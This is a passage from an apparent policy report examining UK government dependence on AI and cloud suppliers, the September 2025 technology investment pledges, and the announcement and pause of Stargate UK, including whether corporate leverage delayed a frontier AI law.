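GOV.UK Chat's cloud provider would be harder to replace than its model. DSIT records that the assistant runs on infrastructure hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and that Claude is hosted in a GOV.UK account there. GDS accesses Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. GDS would have to adjust and retest the assistant to use another Bedrock model, but it would have to move the whole system to leave Amazon. Yet Narayan's 2026 list of companies that had signed AI memoranda did not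 include Amazon.

### OpenAI, Google and Cohere

The Humphrey tools for civil servants already relied on OpenAI before it signed. By July 2025, according to OpenAI, the government had also used the company's technology to build a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK. Consult, a Humphrey tool that uses OpenAI's models, sorts the public's responses to government consultations. OpenAI says that Consult completes in minutes a task that takes officials weeks, and that it leaves important decisions to experts. If ministers consult on a frontier AI law, officials could use a frontier developer's model to sort the responses.

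DSIT said in March 2026 that it had run no trials under the memorandum. In the same month Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation", but did not name a product or give the cost or number of users. Both statements can be true if the ministry's work with OpenAI was not a trial, or if the ministry had arranged it separately from the memorandum.

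The government was also using a Google product before its July 2025 arrangement with the company. Kyle said at the company's conference that officials had already used its Gemini model to build Extract, a tool that turns councils' old handwritten planning documents and maps into data. Google Cloud had won public contracts worth at least £11.1 million since 2023, including one of nearly £4 million with DSIT, according to Computer Weekly. The public sector spends more than £26 billion on digital technology each year, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), so these contracts are a tiny share. The partnership, including the training of civil servants, was still at an early stage in December 2025.

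The MP who questioned Narayan did not ask about Cohere, so the answer does not show whether Cohere's fellowship support and possible pilots have gone ahead.

### The dispute over Google's free services

Critics objected to the Google arrangement as soon as Kyle announced it. Martha Dark, co-executive director of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, asked how ministers could hold American technology giants to account "after we've given Google the keys to the data kingdom". She called the deal "dangerously naive", according to DESIblitz. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, was more concerned about cost. She said such deals might look like good value now but "risk lock-in tomorrow", and that the public needed to know what Google was getting in return.

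A government source argued that the law required no public tender because no payment was involved. That may be right, but it does not explain why ministers chose not to hold a competition. A month later, DSIT held one for the GOV.UK agent, although that work was also unpaid.

Kyle replied that the public sector was already locked in to older suppliers. In his speech he described decades-old contracts with high exit costs, under which companies had trapped public bodies' data on outdated servers and raised prices every year. He argued that moving to the cloud would let those bodies "more freely explore the wider market". He also said that hundreds of police forces, NHS trusts and councils had each been negotiating alone with big technology companies, often paying full price. British companies of all sizes, he said, would get "a fair shot" at contracts whenever possible, partly through a new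 online marketplace for public-sector technology.

DSIT said the deal did not allow Google to train AI models on government data, and that data would go abroad only with legal and security safeguards in place. Google said customers could decide where to store and process their data, including on systems cut off from outside networks. These assurances address much of Dark's concern about data. Her question about accountability is harder to answer, because a government can have full control of its data and still depend on the company that processes it.

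Kyle was right about the old contracts, but his examples also support Parker's warning. The public bodies he described presumably thought their contracts were reasonable when they signed them. Whether moving to Google's cloud makes them freer depends on how easily they can leave it later, and neither Kyle nor DSIT published terms for leaving.

The critics' general concern about dependence later gained some support from MPs. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government. It wrote that the public sector depended on a few large suppliers and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". Its examples were Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, not Google. According to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, the MPs wanted a "period of over-correction", with open-source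 standards and compulsory new competitions for contracts.

### How lock-in develops

A public body usually becomes dependent on a supplier gradually, through decisions that each look sensible at the time.

1. **Free pilot.** The supplier covers the cost, and officials learn what the technology can do by using that supplier's product. Rivals that cannot afford to work unpaid stay out.
2. **Staff training.** Employees learn one company's tools and come to like them. In a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which the company supplied at a discount, 82% of users did not want to return to their old ways of working, as DESIblitz reported.
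3. **Integration.** Developers connect the product to the department's data, and write instructions, safety filters and tests to suit it. An assistant that remembers its users also accumulates records that any replacement would need.
4. **Live service.** The department starts paying and the public starts relying on the service. Managers may close the phone lines or cut the jobs it replaced.
5. **Renewal.** The supplier can now charge more than its rivals, as long as the difference is smaller than the cost of leaving. Suppose that moving a service would cost £10 million and a rival would charge £2 million a year less. The move would take five years to pay for itself, so a department with a three-year budget would probably stay.

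Almost free work for the government can lead to a large contract. Palantir, an American data analysis company, charged the government £1 for services during the pandemic and later won a £330 million NHS contract. The committee has asked ministers to use a break clause in Palantir's NHS deal and to publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

A supplier gains real leverage over regulation once the public relies on a live service that the department cannot quickly replace. Before then, officials can easily end a pilot. Even a supplier of a live service is unlikely to threaten to switch it off, since this would alarm its other customers and probably break its contract. It would more likely warn that a proposed rule would delay the next version of its model or force it to withdraw a feature. In 2025, DSIT would have had a conflict of interest in responding to such a warning, because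 it was responsible for both GOV.UK and the frontier AI bill. Pilots can give a company softer influence earlier, through regular contact with officials and a minister's wish to see a publicised project succeed.

On the public record, none of the four companies had clearly gained leverage over the government through lock-in. Anthropic's assistant for job seekers was still a pilot in March 2026. GOV.UK Chat was about to become a live service, but GDS had already changed the model behind it once. Civil servants were using tools built on OpenAI's models, but it is unclear how hard these would be to replace. Google's training programme was at an early stage and its known contracts were small. Lock-in is therefore a poor explanation for the AI law's early delays, though it could matter more from late 2026 if GOV.UK Chat reaches most of its intended users or DSIT takes the Anthropic pilot nationwide.

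### What spending and deployment records can show

Spending records are least useful in the early stages of dependence, because free pilots hardly appear in them. They can also obscure which company a department relies on. If GDS pays for Claude through Bedrock, for example, the payment may appear under Amazon's name. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found the data on digital spending inadequate even for the government's own decisions. Deployment records, such as DSIT's entry for GOV.UK Chat, are more informative because they identify the model and its host. To measure dependence properly, a department would also have to estimate the cost and time needed to leave a supplier, as the committee wants ministers to do for Palantir.

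Even a good measure of dependence would not show that a company had influenced the rules. The public sector depends most on cloud providers, and Stan (2026) reported in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every public body in the UK relies on American ones. If dependence were enough to shape AI policy, Amazon and Microsoft should have more influence over it than Anthropic or Cohere, whether or not they had signed a memorandum. Dependence can also make politicians want to act against a supplier, as it did for the MPs who called for over-correction. To link dependence to the lack of an AI law, critics would need evidence that ministers or officials considered the risk to a public service when they decided what to do about the bill.

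## The investment pledges of September 2025 and what was delivered

Investment gave companies much more to withhold than free pilots did. On 16 September 2025, for President Trump's state visit, the government announced that American technology firms would put more than £31 billion into the UK's AI and technology infrastructure. The companies had only stated what they intended to spend, in some cases over four years or more, but DSIT's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* described the money as "injected into the UK today".

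Ministers announced the pledges alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal, but the two are separate. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that the deal, a memorandum between the two governments, provides no specific primary funding and commits neither side to particular changes in law or policy.

### How the £31 billion adds up

DSIT gave amounts for seven companies but did not show how it had reached the total. The amounts come to about £31.4 billion.

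| Company | Pledge | Running total | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | £22.0 billion | Four years | AI infrastructure and existing UK operations |
| Google | £5 billion | £27.0 billion | Two years | Data centre, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI | £1.5 billion | £28.5 billion | Not given | Data centre capacity, including a site in Scotland |
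| Salesforce, which sells business software | £1.4 billion | £29.9 billion | To 2030 | UK business and new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder, a British start-up | Over £1 billion | £30.9 billion | Not given | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock, an investment manager | £500 million | £31.4 billion | Not given | Data centres, starting with one west of London |
| Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI | £39 million | £31.4 billion | Two years | Larger London headquarters and more staff |

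Microsoft and Google account for 86% of the total. Google announced its £5 billion separately on 16 September, and *UK and US sign 'Tech Prosperity Deal' worth £31 billion* (Horton, 2025) confirmed that the headline figure includes it.

DSIT attributed the £31 billion to American firms, but it probably counted £1 billion from AI Pathfinder, which is British, because the other pledges on the list total only £30.4 billion. Nvidia's promised investment in British start-ups, for which DSIT gave no amount, could instead account for the difference.

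Other figures for Nvidia do not fit the total. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, lists £11 billion for Nvidia, £22 billion for Microsoft and £5 billion for Google, which alone add up to £38 billion. These figures probably overlap. Nvidia planned to deploy 120,000 of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) with partners in the UK, including up to 60,000 through Nscale. If Nscale buys chips to serve Microsoft, both Microsoft and Nvidia can include the chips' value in the investments they announce. DSIT seems to have avoided this double counting by leaving out Nvidia's £11 billion.

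DSIT gave no amount for Stargate UK either, so its later pause does not reduce the total by any known amount. In the press release, DSIT also mentioned £8 billion from Amazon, $5 billion from Oracle and a projected £10 billion from funds run by the investment firm Blackstone, but it left all three out of the £31 billion. It described the Amazon and Oracle plans as renewed commitments, which is a good reason not to count them again.

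### New money, running costs and imported chips

A pledge gives a company the most leverage if the money is new, the company can still withdraw it, and the country would benefit from it. The seven pledges differ on all three points.

| Company | New or already planned | How firm | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | New total, but it includes running costs and a site Nscale had already announced | Company said contracts or electricity were in place | About half on UK operations, half on capital such as buildings and chips |
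| Google | New total, but it includes a data centre that was already finished | Company's own two-year spending plan | Equipment, plus research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | New, on top of an earlier £1 billion | Company said in February 2026 that the decision was made | Government would not give the split |
| Salesforce | New, on top of $4 billion from 2023 | Company's own plan to 2030 | Probably mostly British staff |
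| AI Pathfinder | Apparently new | Start-up that raised a little over £100 million | Computing capacity, so probably mostly imported chips |
| BlackRock | Unclear | Over £100 million assigned to a first site | Data centres |
| Scale AI | Expansion of an existing office | Target of four times the staff by the end of 2026 | Probably mostly British staff |

Microsoft's pledge matters most because of its size. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to spend $15.5 billion on capital investment and $15.1 billion on maintaining and growing its UK operations. At the exchange rate DSIT used, the spending on operations comes to about £11 billion, more than a third of the £31 billion total. Microsoft already had 6,000 employees in the UK and would have had to pay most of them anyway. It could hardly have threatened to withdraw that money, because doing so would have meant closing a business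 it values.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told reporters that the company had contracts in place or had bought the electricity in advance for the data centres it planned to build. "We will be good for every cent of this investment," he said. This makes Microsoft's pledge sound firmer than most, although Smith was talking about data centres that Microsoft would build, and the best-known project in the pledge was on a site belonging to Nscale.

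Chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, and the UK imports them. A billion pounds spent on chips therefore supports far fewer British jobs than a billion spent on construction or salaries. In March 2026 an MP asked DSIT to break down the £100 billion of private AI investment it said the country had attracted since 2024, and to give the share spent in Britain, but Narayan did neither. Another MP asked whether CoreWeave's money was for new buildings, equipment or rented space. Narayan declined to publish "commercially sensitive details about how individual companies structure their investments", according to Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026).

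The split also affects how long a company keeps its leverage. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told MPs in February 2026 that the company's UK infrastructure was "not on wheels", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). That is true of a building and its power supply, but a company can move chips to another country much more easily and has to replace them every few years. Ministers may therefore worry about the next round of investment long after a data centre opens.

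### The pledges that went ahead

Google has the clearest record of delivery. It opened its data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire in the week of the announcement, TechInformed reported. The article called it a "new £5bn data centre", but the £5 billion also covers research and engineering over the two years to September 2027. Google must have paid for most of the building before those two years began. The opening is weak evidence that the September pledge added anything to what the company already had planned.

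CoreWeave also has working sites. Ben Richardson, who runs its international business, told the same committee that the company had two data centres in the UK and had just committed to a third in Scotland. The first two, in Crawley and London Docklands, were part of its earlier £1 billion investment. The £1.5 billion it pledged in September 2025 is for a campus in Lanarkshire owned by its Scottish partner, DataVita.

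In March 2026 an MP asked how many new data centres had been built as a result of CoreWeave's investment. Narayan gave no number in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *CoreWeave*, 2026), but listed a European headquarters, jobs, and AI computing equipment "across two data centres". Richardson had said that CoreWeave invested "to build" both. CoreWeave may have constructed the buildings or installed its own equipment in existing ones. Either way, it delivered usable computing power, and most of the other companies on the list had less to show by then.

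Milward told MPs that Microsoft's investment "continues irrespective of the technology prosperity deal", which the two governments had suspended by then. Microsoft has since left the largest project named in its pledge, but it could still spend the £22 billion elsewhere in the UK by 2029.

It is too early to judge the three smaller pledges from established companies. Salesforce has until 2030, Scale AI gave itself until the end of 2026 to quadruple its staff, and BlackRock did not set a date.

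### The supercomputer at Loughton

Earlier in 2025, before Microsoft made its pledge, Nscale had announced a $2.5 billion investment in the UK. It promised to build the country's largest sovereign AI data centre at Loughton, in Essex, and said it had signed a contract to complete it by 2026. In September DSIT presented the site again, this time as part of Microsoft's £22 billion pledge. Nscale would build the UK's largest AI supercomputer there, with more than 23,000 advanced GPUs, and Microsoft would rent the computing capacity.

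In March 2026 The Guardian found that the site was still a scaffolding yard. Nscale had just raised $2 billion to expand in Europe, North America and Asia, but electricity turned out to be a more serious problem than funding. In late September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the site might not have enough power until the next decade. Nscale hoped to expand the site from 50 to 90 megawatts. Running continuously at that capacity, the data centre would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical homes.

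Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned Essex data centre three weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), it had been the only publicly announced customer for the site, which Nscale by then aimed to open in 2027. Reuters gave no reason, and Microsoft declined to comment. Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, attributed the withdrawal to concerns about the power supply. The timing makes that the most likely reason, but Microsoft may also have found cheaper capacity elsewhere or decided that it needed less.

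Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) presented the withdrawal as a setback for the country's AI plans. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). But it now needs another large customer, and it has little chance of opening the full site in 2027 unless the grid connection comes much sooner than expected.

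### The Guardian's investigation and the government's reply

The scaffolding yard was one finding in a wider Guardian investigation into AI investment announcements. Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), a trade-press account, reports that the newspaper described the data centre industry as "riddled" with "phantom investments". The Guardian argued that some facilities might not be new investments and that companies had not accounted for the jobs they promised. The reporters' evidence included the state of the Loughton site, the wording of earlier press releases and DSIT's answers to their questions.

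The strongest part of that evidence comes from DSIT itself, which acknowledged that no contract was in place for a £1.9 billion investment, although a press release had said one was signed. The sum is equivalent to $2.5 billion, the amount Nscale pledged. DSIT also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

The scaffolding is weaker evidence. A developer may reasonably leave a site alone until it has planning permission and a grid connection, so an empty site in March made completion in 2026 very unlikely but did not prove that the project was fictitious. "Phantom" also does not describe every pledge, since Google and CoreWeave both had data centres running.

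DSIT rejected the criticism, saying that the AI sector "has attracted more than £100bn in private investment" since Labour took office and had grown 23 times faster than the wider economy in the previous year. Later in March, when an MP asked whether the department audited the commitments in its press announcements, Narayan described the same £100 billion as money that firms "have pledged to invest", which is a much weaker claim. The sector's growth is also compatible with the Guardian's findings, because AI companies can grow quickly even if particular data centres are not built.

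Other MPs and peers asked how the government checked what companies told it. One MP asked what due diligence DSIT had done before it announced Nscale's $2.5 billion. In Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), Narayan answers that delivery and commercial plans are for the investor to confirm. In April, Lloyd answered a House of Lords question about how the government verified investment claims by saying that most large projects had press releases on the government's website. She did not name any process for checking the claims.

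Patrick Sullivan, who runs the Parliament Street think tank, called for a public inquiry into how the money was allocated. Most of it was private money that the government never allocated, so such an inquiry would have little to examine. A simpler remedy would be a public register, updated every year, that lists the amount, contract status and completion date of each pledge. Ministers could still celebrate new pledges, but they would also have to report what happened to them.

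### Why projects failed

Loughton's main known obstacle is its grid connection. A large data centre can draw as much power as a town, and the network company may have to build new lines or substations before it can supply one. Developers therefore apply early, and some apply for sites they may never build, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. In *The UK power grid has a phantom data centre problem*, Khalili (2026) reported in August that the energy regulator, Ofgem, was trying to keep these speculative projects off the grid.

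But Alexander (2026) mapped the industry in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that much of the existing data centre capacity was unused. Some of it may be in the wrong place or unsuitable for AI chips, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers. Demand may also be weaker than developers claim. Richardson told MPs that demand was strong, saying that CoreWeave's unfilled orders had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter, though those orders were for the whole company, not only the UK.

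A company can still open a site if electricity prices are high, but not if the site has no electricity connection. Prices could have influenced Microsoft's decision, since a tenant usually bears the cost of power directly or indirectly, but the company has not said so. The reports on Loughton concern when the electricity would arrive.

AI Pathfinder failed because its two co-founders fell out, according to Hunt (2026) in *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the ‘gun to the head’ meeting*. In December 2025 one of them emailed Michael Dell, a potential backer, alleging that the other had misused funds. Directors then tried to take control of the company, and the dispute went to court, where it ended in July 2026. The project that collapsed was a planned £15 billion data centre in Ayrshire, whereas the £1 billion pledge was for Northamptonshire. The company was unlikely to deliver either, given the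 dispute and the fact that it had raised only about a tenth of the £1 billion.

AI regulation is a poor explanation for either failure. Between the pledges and Microsoft's withdrawal, the UK had no frontier AI law, and ministers had not published a draft. A law might have added to the companies' problems, but even without one, Loughton lacked a grid connection and AI Pathfinder's founders were in dispute. However, the failed projects are not evidence of how many other investments a law would have deterred, because a company that expects strict rules may never announce an investment.

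Local opposition is also a growing risk. Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the public largely opposes the building programme the pledges depend on. Ministers who want the data centres built therefore have to deal with residents and the power network as well as the companies.

### How much leverage the pledges gave

A pledge gives a company leverage only while ministers believe that the company will keep it and that regulation could change that. They can be wrong about both. DSIT did not audit the pledges, so it had no systematic way to tell firm commitments from hopeful ones, and even a weak pledge could in principle have had some influence. A minister might have held back a rule to protect the Loughton supercomputer without knowing that the site had no prospect of enough power until the 2030s.

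Ministers seem to have had less reason to think the AI bill would determine whether most of these projects went ahead. CoreWeave, Nscale and BlackRock build, equip or finance data centres, and Salesforce mainly sells business software. A law on frontier models would affect these companies mostly through their customers. Anthropic and Cohere do not appear among the September pledges.

Google and Microsoft are the exceptions, and together they pledged £27 billion. Google DeepMind is a frontier developer, and Microsoft has its own AI laboratory in London, so ministers had reason to care how both companies would react to a bill. But moving a data centre abroad would probably not have let either company escape the law. If the duties applied to any developer offering its models in the UK, Google would have to meet them whether its computers were in Hertfordshire or Finland. Either company could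 have threatened to cancel a data centre to punish the government, but carrying out the threat would have been expensive for a company that needed the capacity.

When the companies gave evidence to MPs in February 2026, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked what had attracted them to the Tech Prosperity Deal. Milward called it "helpful in focusing our attention", but said that other parts of Britain's investment climate were perhaps more effective. Richardson called it a "helpful backdrop", listed planning and the availability of power among the factors in a decision, and later said CoreWeave had made its decisions before the deal was in place. Both companies said they would continue while the deal was suspended. Their answers make it less likely that ministers had secured the investment with a promise about regulation, though neither witness would have had much reason to reveal such a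 promise in public.

Milward told the committee that "pausing a little rather than running headlong into AI regulation" had served the UK very well, and that the European Union's approach had created real problems for AI companies. He also said that Microsoft supported regulation that helped customers trust AI, and that it had written a draft AI bill of its own. When Byrne asked whether the UK's approach put trade and investment with the United States at risk, Milward answered, "It has not so far." None of this was a threat, and in offering ministers a draft bill, Microsoft was trying to shape the law more than to prevent it.

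Richardson's evidence supports the critics better. He said CoreWeave wanted assurance that the government would continue to support a 15-year investment, and he valued a stable policy framework. A minister who heard this might avoid any new rule that could look like a change of direction, even one that did not apply to CoreWeave. This leverage is weak, but it needs no threat and could affect many decisions. Investors' wish for stability can also favour legislation, since DSIT had argued in January 2025 that a law would give them certainty.

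RUSI warned when the pledges were announced that courting American technology companies could jeopardise Britain's regulatory power. Judging by what was delivered, the pledges were better suited to winning help with grid connections and planning than to influencing regulation. The companies needed these things, and ministers could help with them. Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton left ministers with less of the pledged investment to protect, but it may also have made them more anxious to reassure the companies that were still building.

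## Stargate UK from announcement to pause

Stargate UK is the best test of whether investment gave the companies leverage. OpenAI, a frontier developer, announced a large British project and then paused it, publicly giving regulation as one of its reasons. It had signed its memorandum with DSIT two months before the announcement, so the project links the agreements to the pledges more directly than anything else from September 2025.

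### What the three firms announced

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025. The project is named after Stargate, OpenAI's far larger data-centre programme in the United States. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would run its models on computers in the UK for customers who need their data to stay under British law, for example in public services, finance, research and national security. It presented the project as a follow-up to its July memorandum.

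Nvidia was to supply the chips, Nscale was to expand its British data-centre capacity and install them, and OpenAI was to be the customer. None of the three companies said how much money was involved or who would pay for what. The customer matters most in such an arrangement, because a data-centre operator struggles to borrow billions for chips that nobody has agreed to rent.

OpenAI wrote that it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, "with the potential to scale to 31,000 GPUs over time". An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a supplier produces, in this case computing capacity, and OpenAI had not made one. Both numbers were upper limits, and OpenAI gave no date for the larger one.

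OpenAI's partners and the government used firmer language than OpenAI did. The North East Combined Authority wrote the same day, in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025), that OpenAI would "take" up to 8,000 GPUs in the first phase. Eight days later DSIT announced, in *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, that the companies would deploy the chips "early next year". Nscale (2025) advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in the UK. That figure is the sum of 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton, 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service and all 31,000 for Stargate UK. OpenAI had said only that it might use the Stargate UK GPUs, which made up more than half of Nscale's commitment.

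### The site at Cobalt Park

The companies expected to use several sites but named only one, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside. The government made Cobalt Park part of a new North East AI Growth Zone on the day of the announcement. The zone's other site is at Cambois in Northumberland, about 11 miles north, where Blackstone-owned QTS was already planning a separate data-centre campus.

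Cobalt Park had some advantages. Stellium Datacenters (2025), which already ran a large data centre there, said the campus had the power and connections for AI work at scale. The park's director, Guy Marsden, said in DSIT's press release that AI companies could "start here today", and described a way to expand the power supply to around 500 MVA (roughly 500 megawatts). Installing a few thousand GPUs in an existing building at Cobalt Park was more realistic for early 2026 than building a supercomputer on the scaffolding yard at Loughton. However, the regional property publication Place North East later described the details of OpenAI's project as "scant".

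### Estimating the cost and the power

The firms did not publish a budget for Stargate UK, but their other announcements from the same day allow a rough estimate.

NVIDIA and its partners planned to spend up to £11 billion on up to 120,000 GPUs in the UK (NVIDIA, 2025). That is about £92,000 per GPU, including the building and its power supply. According to Parameter's *Nvidia CEO Invests 500M in UK Startup Nscale*, about 70% of the money was for computing and networking equipment, or roughly £64,000 per GPU. Nscale planned to run 23,040 GPUs on 50 megawatts at Loughton, about 2.2 kilowatts each.

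| | First phase | Full plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (upper limit) | 8,000 | 31,000 |
| Equipment | £0.5 billion | £2.0 billion |
| Equipment, land, power supply and buildings | £0.7 billion | £2.8 billion |
| Power demand | 17 megawatts | 67 megawatts |
| Total cost as a share of £30 billion | 2.4% | 9.5% |

These estimates rely on rounded, promotional figures. Prices vary between generations of chips, and cooling would raise the power demand if Nscale's 50 megawatts covered only the computers. But the conclusion would hold even if the true cost were 50% higher, which would bring the full plan to about £4.3 billion.

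The government was meanwhile advertising a "potential £30 billion" for the growth zone. Blackstone had committed £10 billion to Cambois, which the North East Combined Authority described as separate from Stargate UK. The other £20 billion was to come from "future partners". At £92,000 per GPU, the most GPUs that OpenAI had said it might use for Stargate UK would have cost about 14% of that £20 billion, and the companies did not plan to put all of them at Cobalt Park.

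### The pause in April 2026

OpenAI had hoped to be using the first GPUs by the end of March 2026, but by then none of the three firms appears to have announced that any were in place. On 9 April OpenAI said it was pausing the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was still exploring Stargate UK and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment in infrastructure possible.

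Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting back its ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public, a reason OpenAI left out of the statement. A company about to show its accounts to investors has good reason to drop optional projects such as Stargate UK.

The complaint about energy was credible. British industrial electricity prices were already the highest in Europe before recent geopolitical tensions raised energy costs further, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. If electricity cost 10p per kilowatt-hour more in the UK than at a rival site abroad, running the full 67 megawatts all year would cost about £59 million more. Over five years the difference would be nearly £300 million, about a tenth of the estimated cost of building the project. That could push a marginal project abroad, though a company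 that badly needed British capacity might accept it.

OpenAI had known about the high energy prices from the start, however. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) records that when an MP asked about the pause, Narayan replied that there had been "no change to energy pricing or the regulatory environment" since the government announced the growth zone. He presumably meant government policy on energy prices, since the market price had risen. His point is stronger on regulation, because any British rules that were unsuitable in April 2026 had been equally unsuitable when OpenAI announced the project seven months earlier.

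### Which regulation OpenAI meant

OpenAI did not specify which regulation it objected to. It cannot have been objecting to duties under a frontier AI law, because the UK had no such law. Journalists interpreted the objection differently.

The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) attributed the pause partly to British rules on AI and copyright, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also singled out copyright. The government was reviewing those rules, and OpenAI had a large stake in the result. But copyright law mainly affects how developers train models, and OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run models it had already trained. A change in the law would not have made those computers much cheaper or more useful. OpenAI could still have used the project to put pressure on ministers over copyright, but its public statement did not mention the subject.

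In *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, Quinn linked the pause to uncertainty about Britain's unfinished framework for AI. On this interpretation, OpenAI wanted ministers to settle the rules, not necessarily to abandon the AI bill.

**Planning, the grid and electricity pricing.** City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* listed grid connection delays and a complex planning system among the obstacles to such projects. Sam Richards, head of the pro-growth campaign group Britain Remade, blamed "sky-high energy costs and slow regulation". This reading of "regulation" fits OpenAI's sentence best, because the company was discussing the conditions for building infrastructure and mentioned regulation alongside the price of energy. The existing data centres at Cobalt Park would have made planning less of a problem for the first phase, but not for a large expansion.

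OpenAI may have deliberately left "regulation" undefined. This avoided a public argument with musicians and authors, or with MPs who wanted an AI law, and left ministers to guess what would bring the project back. The press office may equally have chosen a broad word out of routine. Neither explanation supports the claim that OpenAI paused the project because of the frontier AI bill.

### The Guardian's findings in July 2026

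Three months after the pause, the Guardian published an investigation into how the project had come about. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported the main conclusion, that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement. The Chinese technology site IT Home published a more detailed account of the evidence.

Neither OpenAI nor Nscale had met the local authorities in North Tyneside, according to official records that the Guardian obtained through freedom of information requests. Nvidia had met the North East Combined Authority, but only in February 2026, five months after the announcement. The newspaper also learned from the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system, that the site had no connection to the national grid. The developers had proposed their own power supply, but the operator blacked out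 the details before releasing the documents. Cobalt Park's existing data centres already have electricity, so the missing connection is probably the high-voltage one that a much larger site would need.

The evidence that OpenAI never visited is indirect. Council records would not include a private tour with the park's owner, and Marsden had publicly welcomed the project within days. But when the Guardian asked OpenAI whether anyone had gone, the company repeated its April statement. If OpenAI had inspected the site, it could easily have said so. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside but did not say whether the officer had met any officials there.

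Unnamed people familiar with the preparations made more serious allegations to the Guardian. They said the government had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI shortly before President Trump's visit and asked them to put Stargate UK at Cobalt Park. One said ministers urgently needed something big to announce. Another said that the government had all but forced Nscale to take part, that the project never had a realistic chance, and that Sam Altman ended up taking the blame for a publicity exercise.

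Readers cannot tell whether these sources worked for one of the companies, which would have given them a motive to blame ministers. OpenAI and DSIT had also agreed in July to explore growth zones, so the idea was not new in September. Still, the allegations fit the public documents, because companies that had spent months negotiating would probably have had a price, a contract or a firm starting date to announce. The leader of the Conservative opposition in North Tyneside told the newspaper that the announcement had surprised everyone there. That cannot be quite right, because the borough's elected mayor, Karen Clark, supplied a quotation for the regional authority's press release that day. However, she praised the data-centre campus and the growth zone without mentioning OpenAI.

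If the sources are right, ministers asked the companies for a favour by pressing them to announce the project. That could have given the companies leverage, because ministers valued an announcement that only the companies could make, and a company that helps a government may expect some goodwill in return. But it also makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the project as a bargaining tool.

### The notional £20 billion

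The Guardian also asked where the £20 billion from "future partners" came from. The government would not name the partners or explain its calculation, and said only that the figure was the most the site could in theory absorb. It gave a fuller answer to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, saying that £20 billion was what it would cost to build the data centres and buy computing equipment to match a power supply of 1.1 gigawatts. The group called it disingenuous to present construction costs as forthcoming investment.

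The criticism is fair, because the cost of filling a site does not show whether anyone will pay it. By the same method, the government could have raised the "potential" investment by drawing a larger zone. £20 billion is not high as an estimate of the cost, since enough GPUs to use 1.1 gigawatts would cost around £46 billion at the prices in the estimate above.

The government told the newspaper that work on the zone was progressing, that a taskforce under the Technology Secretary and the regional mayor was coordinating planning, investment and training, and that more than 400 of the 1,100 megawatts would be available in 2028. It did not defend the £30 billion figure, and ministers may already have stopped relying on it. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that all five growth zones together had the potential to deliver £28 billion, less than the government had advertised for the North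 East alone.

### Where the project stands

Stargate UK has not formally ended. In July 2026, OpenAI said it was still exploring the project. By October, the news agency AFP was reporting in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) that OpenAI had withdrawn from the partnership. The project does not appear to have restarted.

Narayan said in April that Cobalt Park was in talks with several alternative customers, which he did not name. QTS has begun preparing the ground at Cambois, where it plans to invest up to £10 billion in ten buildings totalling about 720 megawatts, according to Data Centre Review's *QTS reaffirms commitment to North East AI Growth Zone* (2026). Nscale is preparing to list its shares in New York at a reported valuation of up to $35 billion. It told investors in its filing that it depended on a few large customers, which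 AFP identified as Microsoft and Anthropic.

### Pressure for lighter rules, or a commercial retreat

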